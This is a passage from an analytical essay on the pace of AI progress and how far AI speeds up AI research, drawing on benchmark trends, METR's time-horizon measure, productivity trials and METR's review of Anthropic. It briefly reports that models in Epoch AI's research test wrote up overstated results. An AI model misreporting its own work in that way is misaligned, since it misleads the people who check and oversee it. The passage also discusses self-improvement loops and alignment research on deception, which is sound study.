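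The latest gains in mathematics may have been the fastest. FrontierMath is a benchmark whose hardest tier contains research-level problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on this tier in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88 percent. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the start of the year, so the best available model may have improved by less than Anthropic's models did. But the takeoff in mathematics took months if we count from when AI could solve a fair share of research-level problems.

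AI advanced much faster in mathematics than in chess for several reasons. For decades, small teams wrote chess programs and had to wait for faster computers. Language models had billions of dollars in funding and had already learned from mathematics textbooks, and reinforcement learning then gave them practice on problems with automatic checks. The human range is also wider in some fields than in others. AI Impacts (2020) finds that image classification took 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, while StarCraft, a video game, took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* takes Grace's figures as evidence against its author's earlier view that AI would pass very quickly from the least able people to the most able. The newer results in mathematics suggest a quick crossing after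 all, at least for the upper part of the range.

Superhuman performance in one field shows that human level is not a barrier in that field, but it is weak evidence about general ability. The chess program Rybka, for example, could beat any human player but could do nothing besides play chess. The results in mathematics are better evidence, because general-purpose models produced many of them and developers use the same training methods for programming. But most intellectual work can't easily be checked automatically, and the fields where AI improves more slowly determine how long a takeoff lasts.

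### The stall that people reported in 2024

In November 2024 several news reports suggested that language models were no longer improving much. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and started a company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not be better at coding at all. Some OpenAI employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good data. Sutskever had a reason to favour the view that scaling had plateaued, since his company had far less money for large training runs than its competitors, but OpenAI's employees had no such reason.

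OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it would not crush benchmarks, and many users thought it a small improvement for a high price. GPT-5, released in August, disappointed many people who had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and some of them took it as confirmation that progress had stalled.

To check this, we need a scale that covers both old and new models. No single test does, because a test that is hard enough for the models of 2026 would give GPT-4 a score near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It treats a model's expected score on each benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's general ability:

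expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch AI chooses the values that best match all the known results. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

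On this scale GPT-4.5 scored about 11 points above GPT-4, a much smaller gain than the roughly 21 points from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to GPT-4. But this was not a plateau, because GPT-4.5 scored higher than any earlier model not trained in long reasoning, and two points above the straight line that Epoch AI fitted to such models.

Progress had come much closer to a halt a year earlier, when fewer people were talking about a wall. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top of the index as a record. It lasted almost a year, and Claude 3 Opus, which ended it in February 2024, led by only 0.3 points. Over the next 12 months, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by 11 points. This shows that one flat year can be misleading, but it does not prove that larger training runs were still producing gains, because some of the rise probably came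 from better data and better post-training.

GPT-4.5 looked weak mainly because OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored five points higher. GPT-5 later landed almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models. It scored 24 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which was two months old, so people who compared it with the latest models saw little change.

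### How much faster progress became

Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicted the later data. For three of four measures, two straight lines described the data best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

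The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. A change is hard to detect because only about a year of data predates reasoning models. But the result may also be informative, because developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming.

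The timing is uncertain too. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, placed the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. If that date is right, reasoning training cannot fully explain the change.

The other main measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do each task, and uses the average time of those who succeed as a measure of its difficulty. A model then makes several attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

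p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply that k is about 0.6. By the same curve, the model would complete about 70 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and about 28 percent of tasks that take 24 hours.

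A model's time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is based on how long tasks take people. It is often misread as how long a model can work, but models usually finish much sooner than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the code would often be quicker. The horizon also averages very uneven results. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

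| Model | Released | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |

The horizons in the table are rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Most estimates of the doubling time since 2024 are between 3 and 4.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

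In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would gradually slow back to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would soon take up too much of the companies' compute to keep growing so quickly. One rough check is to start from Opus 4.5's horizon of just under 5 hours. A year of seven-month doublings would raise that to about 16 hours, while a year at the faster pace would raise it to nearly 50.

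METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months. The tasks have changed since Opus 4.5, so the comparison is loose, but 40 hours is much closer to the faster pace. The predicted slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, though it could still come in 2027, which the forecast also covered.

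### Whether public models sped up again in 2026

At 14 ECI points a year, another gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about 20 months. If the gap between human experts and clearly superhuman AI is that large, progress would have to speed up further for AI to cross it in only a few months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows no sign of a plateau in released models. The highest score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025, with GPT-5, and to 162.5 in June 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is 14.8 points a year up to GPT-5 and 14.9 a year after it. No model released by mid-August 2026 beat Fable 5, and by then the trend line was two points above Fable 5's score, but that gap is within the margin of error of about three points on each recent score. The figures are from 1 September 2026 and leave out GPT-6.

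Two Anthropic models prompted most of the talk of an acceleration. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the best model two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR was running out of tasks the model could not do. METR (2026) had expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once and 4 reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

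Then came Claude Mythos Preview, in April. In Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported that outside estimates put it roughly on the ECI trend, while Anthropic's own index, which seems to contain more coding and agent tasks, put it about four months ahead. Todd gave four possible explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
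- Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a jump in size that the company could not keep repeating.
- AI was learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with tasks of any length.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd thought the first two most plausible. The third would make time horizons grow faster and faster, because a model that could plan a month's work could presumably plan a year's. One reader reasonably objected that a junior programmer who can finish tasks of several weeks can't necessarily lead a project of several years, so longer tasks must require more than applying the same skills for longer.

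Todd also said in advance that if Mythos succeeded 80 percent of the time on six-hour tasks, that would suggest six months of progress in two months. The METR chart that Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows Mythos reaching that success rate on tasks of about four hours. That was a large improvement on the one hour that Todd gives for Opus 4.6, but short of the six hours in his test.

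Mowshowitz thinks AI research is accelerating, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone fit a simpler account, in which capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and improved at the same pace before and after. The stronger evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has kept for its own use.

### Why a score goes flat

The simplest reason for a flat score is that a benchmark has almost no marks left to gain. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a value of 0.2 for a in the ECI formula, a model's expected score rises from 12 percent to 50, 88 and 98 as its ability rises from 140 to 150, 160 and 170. At 14 ability points a year, each of these steps takes about nine months. The score gains 38 percentage points in the first step and only 10 in the last, even though ability rises at the same rate throughout. If the answer key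 contains mistakes, the score flattens below 100 percent.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, has not reached that stage. The best score was 8 percent in early 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 53 percent in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In November Anthropic reported 74 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, though with tools. METR's older set of tasks did reach that stage. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a plateau there would have reflected the limits of the tasks, not of the models. If better models pull ahead again on a harder test of the same skill, the old test had become too easy to distinguish them.

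In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus points out that Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks only if a 50 percent success rate is good enough, and that plenty of room for improvement remained at 80 or 95 percent.

A score can also go flat because developers have moved their effort to another method. A graph of models without reasoning training would end with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Progress on the same benchmarks was faster than before, but anyone who looked only at the gains from larger pretraining runs could reasonably have called it a plateau. To avoid this mistake, we have to check whether models trained in another way are still improving on the same test. A harder test would not help. Progress in pretraining itself can now be measured more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI published how the *perplexity* of its pretrained models (e raised to the power of the loss) had improved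 over time, and proposed it as a measure of the pace of progress.

We could conclude that a flat score reflects a real limit only after ruling out both of these explanations. The score would have to stay well below the maximum for years while developers tried hard to raise it by different methods. Even that would not prove the limit permanent, since Go programs stayed at amateur level for decades before AlphaGo. The pace of progress would then depend on when somebody found a new method, which is hard to predict from trends.

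### Where AI is still weak

Judgement may be one such limit, and it matters a great deal for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks without a clear right answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet the same generation of models could complete a week's work in software. Epoch AI found that models also struggled to improve through experience at a complex board game. That weakness matters for research if, as Reed argues, people acquire much of their judgement from experience.

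The usual objection to the time horizon is that its tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also criticises the small and unrepresentative group who supplied the human times. METR rated the messiness of its original tasks out of 16, with points for features such as unclear goals. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and that none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

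AI companies have begun to publish figures for real work, which can be used to check extrapolations from benchmarks. Naam calculates from these figures that models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolations give lengths 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also argues that the task length for real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

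The level is much lower, but the growth depends on the success rate we choose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for the company's own research tasks in March and October.

| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's curve to these figures, the length of task at which models succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months, which is only a little slower than on the benchmark. The length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two data points per month are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80 percent figures lie well outside the range that OpenAI reports. Researchers may also have given the models harder work as they improved. But the pattern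 would explain why Naam sees slow growth where others see a boom, since models are succeeding at many more long tasks while still failing at a persistent share of short ones.

That share probably contains several different problems. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. All of this is technical work at the company that built the agents, and a computer can check the results of much of it, so a lack of automatic checks cannot explain all of the unevenness. Some of it may come from knowledge that the company's staff have and the agents lack, in which case better records and tools could remove it quickly. If the cause is poor judgement or unreliability, it could delay AI doing research without people, even while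 scores on every benchmark in the field keep rising.

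## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Research involves choosing what to try as well as carrying it out, so benchmarks of predefined tasks cover only part of it. Several groups have therefore tested AI on AI research itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures from their own work. AI agents working alone have mostly failed at open-ended research, but Anthropic appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, probably in large part because of AI.

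### Agents that do the research alone

A software intelligence explosion needs AI that can invent better training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 percent.

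The comparison sets a high bar for the models, because Epoch AI chose a human method already known to work. Most ideas researchers try are less successful, so a typical human attempt would probably fall short too. A company could also run the models many times and keep the best result. But the models' write-ups overstated their results, so somebody would have to check every one. Automated researchers that built on each other's exaggerated results could waste a lot of compute before anyone noticed.

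Epoch AI also tried two newer models. They did better, but their training had already covered the human method, so their scores partly reflect recall of it. Even so, neither fully solved the task.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had studied without yet publishing their work, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else takes up their question. Still, the agents failed after the engineering, which is the part of the work that AI companies can most easily automate. A self-improving AI would need to judge whether an experiment had answered the question, and these agents could not do that reliably.

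Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. The agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic, looking for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

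Each of those failures had a score, and small models take little compute to retrain, so the agents could quickly test whether a change had helped. But the gain from a new training method is measurable too, so that can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that choosing and adjusting known remedies can often reduce a well-understood failure, while Epoch AI's test required a new idea. The experiment therefore suggests that AI could already do a useful share of the research in a self-improvement loop, but it doesn't show that AI could supply the ideas the loop would need once the known remedies ran out.

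AI can improve quickly at tasks where success is easy to measure. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Code that can be sped up that much was very inefficient to begin with, so a similar gain is unlikely in a real training run that engineers have already tuned. Anthropic also reported that Claude's success rate on its hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May.

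### Trials with human developers

Most AI in research still works alongside people, so it matters how much AI speeds them up. METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

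Those models are long out of date, and maintaining open-source software is not AI research. But the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

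METR does not trust these results, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

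Suppose a developer has two tasks. One takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, and the other takes 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 11, a saving of 63 percent. If the developer submits only the second task to the trial, the measured saving is 10 percent.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true effect, though it notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. Time was also hard to record when developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. The heaviest AI users will be the hardest to recruit for any such trial, and they include many of the researchers who would drive an intelligence explosion.

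Taking 18 percent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. A speedup that small would do little to sustain a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic has published a much larger figure. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day into the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

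More code can even accompany slower work. In METR's first trial, developers took longer with AI but also wrote more lines for each completed task, between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who points this out, nevertheless tried to estimate how much additional research Anthropic's code represents. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else. Kwa's simplest model then gives

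U = M^0.5

Here M and U are the factors by which code and a researcher's total output grow, respectively. When M is 8, U is only 2.8, because reading results, planning and discussion take as long as before.

The estimate barely changes with how easily coding and other work substitute for each other. U is 2.7 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 2.9 with an elasticity of 2. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to produce eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, and AI needs to have made each hour only about 5 times as productive.

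The value of the extra code matters more. Kwa's central estimate from the METR trial is that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job. If that is right, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and U falls to 2.1. One colleague at METR thought the real increase might be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make U about 1.6. Because AI makes code easier to write, people also write things they would not otherwise have bothered with, and some of Anthropic's code goes into products rather than research.

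Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times two quarters later, which is too fast for wordier code to explain most of the increase. That is a fair point about wordiness, but it doesn't address the objection that much of the new code has little value. Kwa's best estimate is that coding agents make researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

A survey METR published in May 2026 also suggests that people gain less in useful output than in speed. Respondents said AI made them three times as fast, at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later. These are self-reports too, and METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

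Anthropic's staff give far higher figures. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls in October, staff using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure probably doesn't apply to a researcher's old job as a whole, because if tasks that took even a tenth of their time went no faster, the whole job could speed up at most tenfold. Staff may instead be thinking of the tasks they now give to AI, including many they would once have skipped.

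Faster researchers do not make the whole company faster in the same proportion, because research also uses compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has suggested a rough formula:

P = L^0.55 × C^0.45

P is the pace of progress, L is the speed at which researchers work, and C is the amount of compute, each as a multiple of its earlier level. The table shows how P changes with L when C stays fixed.

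| Basis for the estimate | Speed of researchers' work | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess after the release of Mythos | 1.55 | 1.3 |
| Growth in code, reduced for longer-winded code | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Growth in code, with every line counted equally | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Staff polls in October | 12 | 3.9 |

The first figure is a low-confidence estimate from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By this formula, researchers have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. The formula also assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily. If σ is below 1, as many sceptics believe, large gains in productivity would add less than the table indicates, and the 12-fold estimate would shrink the most.

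### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better way to measure company-wide progress is to look at the models themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most thorough attempt so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and studied the company's records of training compute, efficiency, headcount and AI use. They also studied test scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

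The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

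Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports. This explains how progress could speed up while released models stayed on their old trend. METR's estimate of the acceleration was about 1.7 before it added the newest models, according to Mowshowitz. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the newer models make a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its expectations probably did not push the estimate up.

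The confidence interval is nevertheless too narrow. Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of how to analyse the scores. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed assumptions such as the distribution of question difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks also mostly test work that is easy to check, and are running out of questions that its best models cannot answer.

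METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than it looks in the data, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, so combining the companies could hide some of Anthropic's acceleration. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right. For the field as a whole, 1.4 seems the safer estimate, because no other company has had a comparable investigation.

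#### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. But by October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

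If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives 1.3 if the overall acceleration is 1.4, and 2.1 if it is 3. By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7-fold effect with compute held fixed would require researchers to work about 2.5 times as fast, which matches Kwa's estimate. This agreement is only weak support for the estimates, because they cover different months and all depend on guesses.

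One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Trying more ideas helps even if most of them fail, provided the company has enough chips to test them.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or compute for training and experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is mild evidence against the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra experiments. The evidence would be stronger if METR had shown publicly that compute for experiments had not also grown faster. METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it is not confident in the conclusion.

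#### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of how fast training methods were improving and details about bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

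That is a sensible reason to withhold details of training methods, but outsiders then cannot assess the 80 percent figure or the conclusion about bottlenecks, on which any extrapolation depends. METR discloses that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work. It also admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

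An earlier episode suggests that Anthropic's public statements can lag behind its private estimates. Its public risk report in August described a large but less than twofold gain in research speed from AI. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given the uncertainty, but 2 was Anthropic's own warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

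METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The risk report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it replaced researchers, which seems to have happened since.

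### How much AI does without help

According to OpenAI records reported by Naam, the company's models, working without human help, succeeded only 86 percent of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In the same records, the task length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time has hardly changed from about 15 minutes during 2026.

A graph from Anthropic shows that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of the company's research and development tasks. Naam points out that the graph shows no tasks that AI completed autonomously. This fits METR's interviews, in which Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR concluded that AI cannot yet advance the core work of training models very much when nobody helps it, but some researchers had seen "signs of life" and thought this could soon change.

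A count of zero autonomous tasks is weak evidence that people are still doing necessary work, because a task that AI plans and carries out may still count as AI-led rather than autonomous if a person reads and approves the result. If reviewers rarely changed anything, a company could quickly move such tasks into the autonomous category by no longer reviewing them. OpenAI's success rates are better evidence because they show how often the models fail when nobody steps in.

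### Why teams speed up when agents fail

An AI agent can speed up a researcher's work a lot even if it can rarely finish that work alone. Suppose a piece of research consists of 20 steps that each take a person 15 minutes. An agent that succeeds at 86 percent of them completes about 17. The researcher spends 2 minutes checking each of the 20 steps and 45 minutes doing the other three by hand. The research then takes 85 minutes instead of five hours, which is about 3.5 times as fast. If all 20 steps have to be right, the agent working alone finishes the whole job only 5 percent of the time.

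This example assumes that failures are independent and easy to spot. An agent may notice some of its own mistakes and try again, which would make it much more useful alone. But misleading write-ups like those in Epoch AI's test take longer than 2 minutes to see through, which would slow the team down.

The failures in open-ended research also matter less to a team because people can supply what is missing. A researcher who has a good idea and knows what would count as an answer can leave most of the programming to AI. On the unpublished questions that Kirgis and colleagues used, the agents did all the engineering but fell short on the research. Anthropic's acceleration has likewise come mostly from AI assisting people. AI's failures in open-ended research are therefore compatible with its speeding up a team's work. But as assistance improves, human judgement takes up more of the remaining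 time, so the gains get smaller. Only AI that supplies the judgement can remove that limit.

Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate is that a self-sustaining loop would require AI to raise research productivity by about 15 percent for every point it gains on the ECI. Released models have gained about 15 points a year, and Anthropic's internal ones have probably gained more. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast over a gain of 15 points, it added about 3.5 percent per point, roughly a quarter of the required 15 percent. Even if overall progress had become three times as fast, the gain would be only about 5 percent per point, still below the 7 percent required if research brings very high returns.

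This calculation is rough, because Anthropic's index is not identical to the ECI and AI help may take months to show up in a finished model. Cunningham and colleagues calculated from engineers' reports that the loop has 60 percent of the required strength, while Naam estimates that it is 5 to 10 times too weak. The result here is closer to Naam's estimate. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, that would explain part of the difference.

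A weak loop can still speed up progress a lot. The pace of progress at Anthropic seems to have doubled while the company kept adding people and chips, so its loop did not have to be self-sustaining. At twice the pace of released models, an advance the size of GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about ten months instead of 20. If the gap between expert-level and clearly superhuman AI is roughly that size, a takeoff could last less than a year without any further acceleration, at least in fields where computers can check the answers.

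The average gain per point may also understate the effect of the newest models. Staff estimates of their own productivity doubled within a few months, and although the level is hard to believe, the increase probably reflects some real improvement. Raising reliability on short steps from 86 to 99 percent would raise an unaided agent's chance of completing the 20-step job from 5 to 82 percent, but would only about double the speed of the assisted researcher in the example. An improvement that looked modest to people using AI as an assistant could therefore make a much larger difference to how much research AI can do alone. For open-ended work, agents would also need to choose the right steps, which was their weakest area in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues.

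## What forecasters expect and how accurate they have been

Most published forecasts give a date for some level of AI, but the date alone does not show how fast a takeoff the forecaster expects. Two people could each put the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 at 20 percent and still disagree almost completely about takeoff. One might think AI has a 20 percent chance of automating its own research in time, and that superintelligence would then certainly follow. The other might put the chance of automation at 80 percent, but the chance that superintelligence would quickly follow at only 25 percent.

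Some forecasts cover only the arrival of automated research. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. Clark considers it nearly impossible to forecast what would happen after that.

### What surveys have asked

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a median chance of 10 percent that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

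Some respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, which held that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of those who answered, 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent gave it about an even chance, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. When the survey went to a much larger group in 2023, about half of respondents again gave the argument at least an even chance.

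The 10 percent figure may understate how likely respondents thought a fast takeoff was, because the two years begin only when machines already beat workers at everything, and much of a takeoff would have happened by then. The survey is also old, and its respondents had never seen AI do research.

The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when they expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

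Those dates fit a takeoff of any length. By the time AI beat strong professionals in every such occupation, it would already have passed them in most, so a takeoff that ended in 2050 could have begun in 2030 or in 2049. The panel also answered before most of the year's results in mathematics and before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

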